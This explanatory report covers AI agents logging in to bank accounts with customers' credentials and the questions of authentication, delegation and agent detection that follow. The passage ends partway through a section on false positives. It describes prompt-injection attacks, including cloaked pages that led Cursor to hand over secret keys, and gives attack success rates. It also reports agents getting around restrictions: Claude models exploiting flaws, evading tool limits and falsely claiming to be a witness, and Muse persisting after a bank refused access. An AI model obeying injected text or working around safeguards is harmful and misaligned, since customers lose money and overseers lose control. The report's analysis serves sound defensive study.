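# How banks should distinguish and treat AI agents that log in with customers' credentials

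## What happens when an AI agent logs in to a bank account

In the autumn of 2026, large US banks found AI agents operating in their customers' accounts. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. In most of the cases described in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), customers had let the agent log in with their own usernames and passwords. Several banks began to block or restrict the agents that October, though executives conceded that customers will continue to want them.

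Much of the difficulty in recognizing an AI agent is that a bank never sees who is at the keyboard. Even in an ordinary login, the bank infers everything about the visitor from the requests that a browser sends to its servers.

### An ordinary login, step by step

Suppose a customer uses her laptop to pay a plumber $400. When her browser requests the bank's login page, the bank can see the internet address the request came from. The address indicates the network operator and a rough location, here a home broadband line in the city where she lives. The request also includes a user agent string, which names the browser and the operating system. It may include a cookie, a small piece of text that the bank's website gave the browser on an earlier visit so that the bank can recognise the laptop. Scripts on the page can then report finer details, such as screen resolution, time zone and the rhythm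 of her typing.

The customer enters her username and password. The server runs the password through a one-way function and compares the result with the one on file. A match shows only that whoever is typing knows the password.

The second factor comes next. The Dallas Fed tells bank customers that multifactor authentication requires a user to present two or more credentials. The bank texts a six-digit code to the phone number on the customer's account, and she copies it into the page. The code is evidence that somebody with access to her messages took part in this login within the last few minutes. Many banks ask for it only when the device is unfamiliar or something else looks odd, so she may skip this step on her own laptop.

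Web servers treat each request as new, so without a session the customer would have to send her password with every click. A session is the period after login in which the bank treats every request from her browser as hers. The server generates a long random string, stores it with her account and sends it to her browser as another cookie. The browser attaches the string to every request until she logs out or the string expires. During that time, the bank checks the string instead of asking her to prove her identity again. Anyone who copies the string can use it. Notebookcheck, discussing an AI agent's remote browser, points out that such a cookie gives access to an account without the password or the second factor.

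Services often keep a short record of each session. Outside banking, for example, OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* lists details of the device and sign-in: the device or browser, an approximate location, the sign-in time and whether the device is trusted.

Her browser requests the balance page, then submits a form with the account to debit, the payee and the amount, along with the session cookie. The form has no field for who clicked. The bank's software may compare the payment with her past ones, and a new payee or a large sum may trigger a step-up check, which requires extra proof of identity or approval before a risky action. If no check is triggered, the $400 leaves the account. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, told a panel discussion that checking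 identity only at login is among the things holding banks back.

### The same login with an agent

A browser agent is an AI agent that works through ordinary web pages by reading, clicking and typing. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes how this works as a loop. The program gives the language model the current page as its underlying structure of text and buttons, an annotated screenshot, or both. The model returns an instruction to click a button or type into a box, automation software carries it out in a real browser, and the loop repeats with the changed page. The bank's servers therefore receive ordinary browser requests. The other information they receive depends on where the browser runs and who supplies the password.

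Some agents run in the customer's own browser, either as an extension, like Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, or as a feature of the browser itself. An extension from OpenAI lets ChatGPT use a session that the customer has already opened in Chrome. Here the customer logs in as usual, typing the password and copying the code herself, and only then tells the agent to pay the plumber. The agent's requests carry her cookie and come from her address and her browser. Many agents use browsers built on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, so the user agent string is generic, and agents on a home computer send their traffic over a home connection. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the address nor the user agent string separates such agents from humans. That leaves the manner of typing, scrolling and clicking, which they measured. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist,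 told the American Banker panel that he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his. He was guessing about one bank, though he is well placed to do so.

The customer in this version has given her password to nobody. Advice such as Bank of America's, which Collins (2026), in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, reported, does not reach her. Nor would the bank necessarily notice a precaution on her side. In Atlas, a browser that OpenAI sold on its built-in agent, the agent paused on sensitive sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure that the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. The pause took place on the customer's screen. (OpenAI has since closed Atlas, after ten months, as Hale (2026), in *OpenAI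 shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, reported.)

The bank gets quite different evidence when the agent uses a remote browser run by its maker. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how sign-in works in a browser hosted in the cloud. When ChatGPT reaches a sign-in page, it pauses while a second model checks the request, and the place where the customer's details would go, for signs of phishing, meaning a fake page that collects passwords. The customer can inspect the web address and a preview of the form. She then types her username and password, and a security code if the site requires one, and the form sends the login details straight to the remote browser. The model does not receive the username or password, and ChatGPT does not store them. The agent resumes its task in the open session, which remains available for later tasks until it expires.

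The first request the bank receives probably comes from a data centre, from a browser with no cookie from earlier visits. Most banks would then ask for a second factor, and they would get the right code because the customer has her phone. The bank therefore has a correct password and a fresh, correct code from an unfamiliar machine and location. A criminal who lures the customer to a fake bank page and relays whatever she types produces much the same evidence.

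After the login, the session cookie is stored on a machine that the customer does not own and that keeps running when her laptop is shut. A reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* logged in to two sites from an iPhone and found both sessions open on a Mac as well, because both devices controlled the same remote browser. Either way, a site's session record would show the remote machine. Some sites' security measures kept the reviewer out. Another, Apple's dashboard for affiliate links, demanded a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell humans from software, so the reviewer took over the remote browser, solved several, and let the agent continue. The CAPTCHAs correctly confirmed that a human was present, but an agent did the work that followed. None of these sites was a bank, and banks tend to be stricter. They also tend to end idle sessions within minutes,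 which limits how long an agent can use one login.

An operator that stores the password avoids this limit, because its agent can log in again whenever a task requires it. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and has a built-in browser that the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that passwords go into secure storage on that machine and that Muse can use them without seeing them, even when people type them into the browser themselves. A separate agent, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions such as a purchase. OpenAI's "dots", assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between chats, have been able to sign in to websites with a customer's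 saved logins since 2 December 2026, once she approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says the model does not receive the password when the customer uses the password manager 1Password. Customers can still paste a password into the chat, though OpenAI advises against it.

If the agent makes the plumber's payment with a stored password, it may log in at three in the morning, while the customer is asleep. The bank receives the right username and password. If the bank then texts a code, the task stalls until she wakes up. If it emails the code, an agent with permission to read her mail, which Muse users can grant, could in principle fetch the code itself. If the bank marked the remote browser as a trusted device after an earlier visit, it may not ask for a code at all.

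Keeping the password away from the model helps protect against the model leaking it, but the bank still receives the same characters in the same form. Manic (2026), in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks*, stresses that Muse browses the web as the user's own activity. Muse keeps a complete audit trail, but Meta offers it to the user, not the bank.

### Who is acting, what they may do, and for whom

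A bank login combines three questions: who is acting (authentication), what that party may do (authorisation), and on whose behalf the party is acting (delegation). Clerks in a bank branch routinely check these separately. When a man comes to the counter with a letter from his elderly mother, the clerk checks his identity card (authentication), reads in the letter that he may withdraw up to $500 (authorisation), and compares the signature on the letter with the mother's signature on file (delegation). If the signatures don't match, the clerk can refuse the withdrawal even though the man has proved who he is.

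When someone or something logs in online with the right password, the bank assumes that the visitor is the customer, that she may do whatever the account allows, and that she is acting for herself. This works tolerably well as long as only the customer knows the password, because the second and third assumptions then follow from the first. But a password is strictly a means of authentication, and once the customer shares it, the bank can conclude only that the visitor is the customer, someone or something she gave it to, or a thief. A second factor helps less than it might seem to, because a correct code shows that the customer took part in the login but little about what she wanted done afterwards.

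A password doesn't show the bank what a customer has authorised her agent to do. She may tell the agent only to check her balance, but the bank never receives that instruction, and the session it opens lets the agent do everything she can. The limit exists only in the agent's settings and works only if the agent follows them. Other arrangements let the bank enforce limits. Ward gave the example of corporate treasury systems, which already let software move money over direct connections with limited, logged authority. Open banking does something similar for consumers' data with access tokens, which are revocable digital passes that each allow only stated actions.

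Delegation is handled worst, because nothing in the payment form shows that one party is acting for another. According to Athinathan in the American Banker report, a bank must confirm who the customer is, whether the software is the agent that represents this customer, whether that agent may act at all, and whether the customer intended the specific action it took. The first two checks require two identities and a link between them, but a password supplies at most one identity. The last check goes beyond authorisation, because an agent with all the necessary permissions can still pay the wrong plumber.

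### Three visitors with one password

A bank that receives a correct username and password may be dealing with the customer, the customer's agent, or a criminal with stolen credentials. It wants to serve the customer and stop the criminal. How it treats the agent is a matter of policy, but it can hardly apply that policy if it cannot tell the agent from the other two.

Engineers designed the older fraud controls to sort visitors into customers and criminals, and for a long time those two categories were nearly enough. Legitimate customers were human, and software at the login page was mostly a bad sign because criminals use it for credential stuffing, in which a program tries stolen pairs of usernames and passwords on many sites. Budgeting services also logged in with customers' passwords, but they mainly copied data, and a bank could make exceptions for the firms it knew. The controls treated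 an unfamiliar device or a data-centre address as evidence of a criminal, and a known laptop on a home connection as evidence of a customer.

A bank may classify a customer's agent as either the customer or a criminal, depending on where the agent's browser runs. If the agent uses her own browser, it looks like her. If it uses a remote browser, it looks like an account takeover, even when she typed the password and the code a minute earlier. Adding a third category for AI agents would not solve the problem, because criminals can use agents too. A criminal could even give stolen credentials to the same commercial product that honest customers use. His agent would then match theirs in address, browser and style of clicking, and differ only in whose instructions it was following.

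One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to distinguish one agent from another, and to know whether a user authorised an agent or the agent got into the account without permission. In a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention firm, 52% of banks could not tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with an average of about 40% across industries, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. Darwinium sells products for this problem, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but it fits what the executives describe.

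The word "rogue" makes the reports harder to interpret. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, while people familiar with the matter said that it had begun blocking outside agents, which customers choose and other companies run. Both statements can be true, since an agent that a customer invited is not obviously rogue. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills described many of the cases as customers giving a username or password to an agent that the bank had not vetted. Agents that nobody invited should be classed with criminals, but an invited agent that oversteps its instructions is still the customer's agent, and the bank's problem with it is one of authorisation.

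Banks have three broad ways to respond. They can block outside agents and let only humans log in. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase does this when it detects an agent using a customer's credentials. Banks can also verify agents, admitting those that prove which software they are and which customer they act for. Meta is developing a protocol for this, called Poppy, with the customer-service company Sierra. Or banks can give agents a separate channel with narrower powers. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude place trades that the user approves, but not withdraw money.

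## What can go wrong when a customer's own agent has the password

A customer may give a genuine agent her bank password, or log in for it, and ask it to pay the plumber. She can still lose money, because the agent's operator may leak the password, text written by a stranger may redirect the agent, or the agent may make a mistake. The password makes each of these worse because it opens the whole account, not just the part the task requires.

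By early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a loss from a real bank account by any of these routes. Mills, who first reported agents inside accounts at large US banks, described no customer who had lost money. Koh and Chee (2026), in *OCBC blocks AI agents like Muse from transacting on users’ behalf*, report that DBS, Singapore's largest bank, has not observed any unauthorised access by outside agents. But losses may have gone unrecognised, because a bank that cannot tell an agent from its customer will probably record an agent's wrong payment as the customer's own, or as ordinary fraud. So far, the evidence for these risks comes from laboratory tests, security flaws that researchers found, and what agents have done on other websites.

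### Leaks from the operator

An operator may hold the customer's password, an open session, or both. A stolen session cookie works only until the bank ends the session, but a stolen password works until the customer changes it. The thief will usually still need the code from her phone to use the password. A break-in at an operator could also expose many customers at once, whereas a criminal with a fake bank page collects passwords one victim at a time.

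Meta's Muse has produced the most evidence so far. The agent runs on a virtual machine that also stores the user's saved passwords and other data, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). Less than three weeks after the launch, Reuters revealed a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had found it and reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme. Meta then strengthened its safety warning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). An attacker who got into the machine would not necessarily have been able to read the passwords, which Meta says are in secure storage. But Muse can fill in a password without seeing it, and an intruder who controlled its browser might have been able to do the same, or to use a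 bank session that was already open.

Information can also leak without a break-in. In October, researchers reached 6,800 conversations that people had shared from Muse, including internal company documents, and Meta suspended the sharing feature (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). The saved passwords were stored elsewhere, but a chat with an agent that pays bills is likely to contain payees and balances, and may contain a pasted password.

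Both incidents show that even a customer who keeps her own laptop free of malware now depends on the operator's security, which she has no good way to inspect. They happened at one company, Meta, in the first weeks of a new product that many people were probing, so they don't show that Meta is worse at security than other operators.

### Text that redirects the agent

Prompt injection is text that someone places where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow that person's instructions instead of the customer's. It works because the customer's request and the web pages and emails the agent opens all reach the language model as text in much the same form, so the model has to judge which parts are instructions and which are only information. Developers train models to make this distinction, but nothing enforces it the way a bank's payment form keeps the payee separate from the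 amount.

Suppose the customer asks her agent to find the plumber's invoice in her email and pay it. Anyone can send her an email, and one might contain instructions written for software, disguised as a new policy or a verification step, to send the money elsewhere. She might never see them, because the agent is reading her email for her.

Hostile text can reach the agent from a website unrelated to the bank. Browsers have long kept websites apart, so a page in one tab cannot read or click in a bank session in another. An agent that reads the page and can also act in the bank session bypasses that separation. If the agent compares plumbers online while its remote browser is still logged in to the bank, hostile text on any page it reads could lead it to act in the account.

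A customer may not be able to spot a malicious page by looking at it herself. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) shows that a website can recognise an agent from its technical traits and send it a different page from the one that people see. Zychlinski, of the software security firm JFrog, built an internal site with ordinary documentation for programmers. When the server recognised an agent, it sent a version that demanded a secret key stored on the user's computer as proof of identity. The coding agent Cursor handed over the key with each of the three models tested. Little can be concluded from this success rate, because the test used one small site, one agent that was not doing banking, and models that are now old. The concealment matters more, because it would also fool a security scanner that looks like a human visitor. One of Zychlinski's proposed defences is for agents to vary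 their traits and blend in with people, but a bank would want agents to be easy to tell apart from people.

The most thorough recent test of success rates is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Perplexity, an AI search company, and Purdue and Rutgers universities. The researchers started with about 1.1 million suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three language models, voting twice each, classified 58,036 of them as containing a real injection. So people are already planting injections on live websites, but the figures don't measure how often an agent meets one, because filters had picked out most of the pages in advance.

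To test attacks, the researchers gave agents 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, a sealed copy of a working environment with invented private data. Each task included a page containing an injection, and the researchers defined beforehand what would count as a successful attack. If the original injection failed, other models studied what the agent had done, rewrote the injection and tried again, up to 64 attempts in total. Some of the attacker's goals concerned only the agent's answer to its user. Others required the agent to change something, which is closer to making a payment. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

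| Model running the agent | Original text | Revised text, all goals | Revised text, answer only | Revised text, action required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
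| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The last column matters most for a bank, and the two strongest models did far better on it than the rest. But an attack that changes the agent's answer can also cost money. If the customer asks for the plumber's account number and the agent gives her one from a stranger's text, she may approve the payment herself. Asking her to confirm it would show her the same wrong number.

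Saban (2026) found apparently the opposite in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*. Saban wrote attacks by hand using techniques from earlier papers and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 across eight mock websites, including a bank. None of 140 attempts on tasks with several steps succeeded, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. Saban excluded two cases in which an agent stopped early while checking a bank balance, because the correct balance had changed during the experiment. An automated attacker with five tries per case also never succeeded in 100 runs.

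Fixed text rarely worked in either study. The studies differ in how persistent the attacker was, and I think 64 attempts is more realistic, since a criminal can subscribe to the same agent and rehearse in private. But the attackers in the sandbox refined their text against a known task, while a real attacker has to guess what the customer asked for, which isn't hard when the task is as common as paying an invoice. I would therefore read the revised-text figures as what a determined attacker could achieve against a predictable request. They probably overstate the danger from any one hostile page that an agent happens to open.

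Models are quickly getting better at resisting attacks. Saban cites Anthropic's own browser test, in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. Yet attacks on the later Sonnet 5 succeeded in 31% of the cases that Chen and colleagues ran, so a good score against one attacker is weak evidence that a model will resist a more persistent one. Neither study ran repeated, adaptive attacks on the models released in the autumn of 2026.

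Operators can add a separate model that screens pages for injections, and there is reason to think this would help. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had recognised it as an attack when asked only to look for one. But the screens also stop harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general model they tested, flagged about one harmless page in seven. A small detector they trained for the job flagged between 1.4% and 7.4% of harmless pages, depending on page format, but it may do worse elsewhere because they trained and tested it on the same collection.

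### Honest mistakes

An agent can also get a payment wrong when nobody interferes. If a customer tells it to "pay the plumber what I owe him", it has to work out which plumber, which invoice and whether the customer already paid a deposit. It may choose a payee with a similar name or pay the original quote instead of the final bill. If the confirmation page fails to load, it may submit the form again and pay twice. People make these mistakes too, but a customer who types the amount herself has at least one chance to notice an error.

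How agents respond when blocked is perhaps more worrying. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or a fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own page-fetching tool. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and claimed to remember seeing someone in the area, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic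 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

None of these four categories is about banking, but a bank's website has many deliberate obstacles, such as transfer limits, warnings about unfamiliar payees and step-up checks. An agent might try to get around them, for example by splitting one payment into two to stay under a limit. The nearest thing to a banking example is a test by Koh and Chee, journalists at *The Straits Times*, who told Muse to access an existing account at OCBC, a Singapore bank that blocks outside agents. Muse got an "access denied" page, which was a clear refusal, but it kept trying without further prompting, reached the login page and asked the user for her credentials. This was a single trial, and Muse did leave the login to her.

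Laboratory results of this kind may overstate how badly agents behave in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong. Some models seem to fail partly because they misjudge what the test is for. This caveat applies less to Anthropic's cases, some of which came from the company's internal use, and to Muse at OCBC.

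According to Mills, banks have seen some agents contact call centres or appear to act independently of their users' instructions. Banks often cannot tell whether a customer directed a given action, so some of these agents may have been doing what their users wanted. *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), by the US research organisation FinRegLab, lists misaligned incentives alongside misaligned instructions as a consumer-protection risk. For example, an agent whose maker earns a commission on savings accounts could choose the wrong account for a customer without malfunctioning.

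A mistake is easier to repair if it is noticed early. Bank of America is working with agent providers to avoid cases where customers cannot trace money an agent has moved, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026).

### More authority than the task needs

At many banks, an agent that logs in only to check whether the customer's salary has arrived can also add a payee, change her contact details, apply for a loan or ask to close the account. Security engineers try to give each program only the powers its task requires, a rule called least privilege, but a customer who shares her password cannot limit her agent this way.

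Excess authority seldom causes a failure, but it determines how much the failure costs. The expected loss is roughly the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the money the agent can reach. If the chance is one in a thousand a year, the expected annual loss is $20 for an agent that can reach $20,000 and 50 cents for one that can reach $500. Better models and safer storage make failure less likely, but an agent with the password can still reach as much money as the customer's login allows. The US brokerage Robinhood limits the money within reach by using agent accounts that hold separate funds under set limits, according to American Banker.

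If an error or a prompt injection leads an agent to change the phone number on the account, the bank will send security codes to the wrong phone even after the agent has finished. The customer cannot withdraw only the agent's access. She has to change her password and hope that the bank also closes any session the agent still has open.

The operator's controls offer some protection, but they are coarse. Meta told Koh and Chee that Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions and lets users choose which apps on their phones it can access. That choice may determine whether Muse can open the bank's app, but it doesn't limit Muse to checking the balance once there. Approval is the stronger protection if the customer reads what she approves, but she may not, since she uses the agent to save herself the trouble.

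### What customers get in return

Customers take these risks because agents can do useful work. The clearest gain is higher interest. If a customer has $10,000 in an account that pays nothing, an agent that moves it to a savings account paying 4% earns her $400 a year. Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits this way. The lenders have their own reasons to worry about this, but their worry suggests that they take the possible gain to customers seriously.

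The same example gives a rough idea of how much risk would be worth taking. If the worst outcome is that she loses the whole $10,000 and nobody refunds her, the extra $400 makes up for a risk of up to 4% a year. If the bank had to refund her, she could accept a much higher risk, because the bank would bear the loss. The attack tests cannot show whether the real risk is above or below 4%, because they measure how often an agent obeys hostile text once it encounters it, and nobody knows how often a customer's agent will encounter any.

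An agent helps less with regular bills, which banks already automate, than with irregular ones like the plumber's. It can notice the invoice in her email, check the due date and prepare the payment. She also has less to keep track of, which may be worth more to her than avoiding the late fee.

The strongest case for letting agents log in is probably that of people who struggle with websites because of poor eyesight, unsteady hands or unfamiliarity. Many of them already rely on a relative who logs in with their password. That breaks the same rule, since a Chase spokesperson told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. An agent is available at any hour and has no personal motive to steal, but it might empty the account because an email told it to, which a relative is unlikely to do.

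Customers also fall for fraud when they act alone. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than the year before, including $5.7 billion to investment scams, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by American Banker. An agent might refuse to send money to an obvious scammer, or it might be fooled more easily than its owner. A fair comparison would need loss rates for similar customers with and without agents, and no study with those figures appears to be public.

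Banks and agent makers also appear not to have published 2026 figures on how many customers let an agent log in to a bank, or how many bills agents have paid. The evidence of demand is indirect. DBS discourages customers from giving their credentials to outside agents, but its chief executive, Tan Su Shan, said in November that the bank was studying how customers could use agents safely for lower-risk transactions, as Koh and Chee report. *The Straits Times* has also reported that AXS, a Singapore bill-payment company, is working with Visa and Mastercard to let agents pay bills without logging in to several apps.

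## Telling an agent from a customer or a criminal

A bank has to detect agents before it can treat them differently from people. Bot detection means using technical and behavioural signals to judge whether a visitor is software. A fingerprint is a set of these signals that distinguishes one kind of visitor from others.

In 2026, two university groups measured how well these signals identify AI agents. Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum, and recorded seven browser agents and 56 undergraduates using it. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues recorded six agents and 30 people on a site of small test pages, along with three crawlers, an older kind of program that follows links and copies pages.

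Both groups found that agents differed most from people in how they typed, scrolled and clicked. Signals collected before a visitor interacts with the page were less useful for identifying agents, and an agent running in the customer's own browser shares most of those signals with her.

### From the network address to the mouse

A bank can use the network address to detect an agent that uses a remote browser, because the browser runs in a data centre and few people bank from one. But a customer may also appear to be in a data centre if she uses a VPN, a service that passes her traffic through its own machines. An agent on her own laptop or phone has the same address as she does, so the bank can't tell them apart by address.

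The address is more useful in combination with other signals. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) examined about 507,000 requests from 20 bot services for traits that contradict each other, such as an address in one part of the world and a browser clock set to another. Checking for these contradictions raised the share of requests caught from 55% to 77% for DataDome and from 47% to 71% for BotD, both commercial detectors. The bots were conventional ones in disguise, so the percentages may not apply to AI agents. But remote agents can also have odd traits. Wang and colleagues found that the remote browser of Manus, one of the seven agents they studied, reported universal time, which few customers' laptops would.

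The browser and the bank's server next agree on how to encrypt the connection, in an exchange called a handshake. The browser first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Programs that use different networking software send different lists, so a server can reduce the message to a short code and look it up. Kang and colleagues identified all three crawlers this way without error. The agents were harder to identify because they ran real browsers, mostly Chromium, and sent almost identical messages. The clearest difference was whether a browser listed one encryption method, AES, ahead of another, ChaCha20. Chromium's order depends on whether the computer's processor has special circuits for AES. The order set two agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, apart from the other four, but it probably reflected the machines they ran on. If an agent uses the customer's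 own Chrome on her laptop, the browser performs the same handshake as when she banks by herself.

Each request then carries headers, short lines of text that include the user agent string and usually the visitor's preferred language. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT never sent a preferred language, and their headers identified the browser as "headless" Chrome, which runs without a window. Nobody banks by hand in a browser without a window, so that header almost certainly means software is making the request. Browser Use's headers looked more ordinary, but 89% of its requests combined values that no real browser sends together. Skyvern's headers were the closest to a person's. When an agent works through an extension in the customer's Chrome, the browser writes the headers, so they match the ones the bank received when she last logged in.

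Wang and colleagues also used scripts on the page to read the browser's traits, such as its fonts and memory, and turned them into 418 features. ChatGPT's remote agent stood out because it reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. A bank that saw this unusual configuration in thousands of accounts would have even better evidence. But Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, because all three reported the Mac's own traits, just as they would report those of a customer's laptop.

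An agent can use the customer's own browser, but the customer's behaviour is harder to imitate. The agent still has to enter the plumber's name and the amount, and scripts can time each key press and track the pointer and scrolling. ChatGPT's agent, Atlas and Perplexity's Comet browser pasted whole pieces of text. Claude for Chrome normally filled in fields without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but on average left only 1 to 10 milliseconds between releasing one and pressing the next. The students left much longer and more varied gaps, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last.

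The agents also scrolled in jumps. Some went straight to the button they needed, which suggests that they were reading the page's underlying code. Others moved down a bit at a time, as if checking a screenshot after each step. The students scrolled more smoothly and, in most comparisons, for longer. Mouse movement was one of the strongest signals. A person's pointer moves across the screen between clicks, but the pointer of every agent Wang and colleagues tested appeared on the button at the moment of the click.

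Kang and colleagues did record pointer movement between clicks for Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The results probably differ because the two studies tested different products. Kang and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's general tool for operating a computer, while Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Chrome extension. So behaviour seems to depend more on the software that drives the browser than on the model behind it. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, reached the same conclusion from 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. If they are right, an operator could unintentionally change its agent's fingerprint with a routine update.

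Behavioural signals weaken somewhat when the agent shares the customer's browser. The customer logs in herself before the agent takes over, so the bank has to keep monitoring the session after login. An agent that only reads the balance may click once or twice, which gives the bank very little to measure.

### How far to trust a perfect score

Both groups trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify each visitor as a particular agent or a person. They scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of visits labelled, say, "Manus" that were Manus, and recall is the share of Manus visits that received that label. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier that finds every Manus visit but is wrong half the times it applies the label scores 0.67. The table gives the average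 F1 across all types of visitor.

| Signals | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 0.852 | not tested |
| Handshake and connection settings | 0.744 | not tested |
| Headers | 0.790 | not tested |
| Browser traits | not tested | 0.822 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| All combined | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of 0.822 for browser traits is low mainly because the classifier confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude with one another. It had less trouble telling people from agents, because the students brought their own computers and none of these happened to share a fingerprint with any agent. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that this would never happen in practice. The separation would not hold at a bank, since an agent in a customer's own browser would share nearly all of her browser traits.

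The behavioural score also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of their tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser traits raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but an agent on the customer's laptop would share her browser traits. A bank would therefore have to train a detector on its own pages, including its payment forms, and could not rely on one trained on shopping sites.

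Detection also takes time. Wang and colleagues' classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or one minute with browser traits added. After three requests, which a browser may send while loading a single page, the combined F1 in Kang and colleagues' tests was only somewhat above 0.60. A bank that decides at the login page would have evidence of that quality, but it would have much more by the time the visitor submits a payment.

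The design of Kang and colleagues' test may have inflated their perfect score. Their behavioural features included which test pages a visitor had opened. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs, whereas the human participants were supposed to complete every page. The classifier could have separated those four agents from people by this alone, and a bank would not have that clue on its own website. The 30 people also all used the researchers' laptop, which protected their privacy but meant the classifier could have learned to recognise the laptop. When the researchers removed features that could reveal the machine or network, the F1 for recognising people by their handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84.

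The samples were also small. A detector that makes no mistakes with 30 people could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a fifth of their 546 human visits, or about 109. Even with a perfect result on that many visits, the true error rate could be as high as 2.7%. The real uncertainty is larger because each student made several visits.

Neither test site involved a bank or an account with money in it. The agents weren't trying to hide, and software can imitate any of these signals to some degree. The products also change quickly. OpenAI has already closed Atlas, one of the seven agents Wang and colleagues tested.

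Detectors that websites already use may do much worse than these classifiers, because they were designed to find other kinds of software. Wang and colleagues turned on the controls against AI bots in the free plan of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. The other six agents finished their tasks. Banks can buy stronger products, so this result is closer to the minimum they can expect.

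Choudhary and colleagues tested one possible reason for such failures. They trained four detectors only to tell people from conventional bots, then showed them AI agents. Three mistook between 30% and 39% of the agents for people. The fourth caught them all, but the researchers think it relied on coincidences, such as missing scroll events. When they retrained three types of detector with "agent" as a third category, all three recognised every agent. But the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents were filling in forms and reading pages, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell those activities apart. The study is therefore stronger evidence that detectors need examples of agents than that such examples will make them perfect.

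### What errors do to a million logins

A false positive is a human customer the bank mistakes for an agent or an attacker. Even a detector that rarely makes this mistake can produce many false positives, because nearly all visitors are people.

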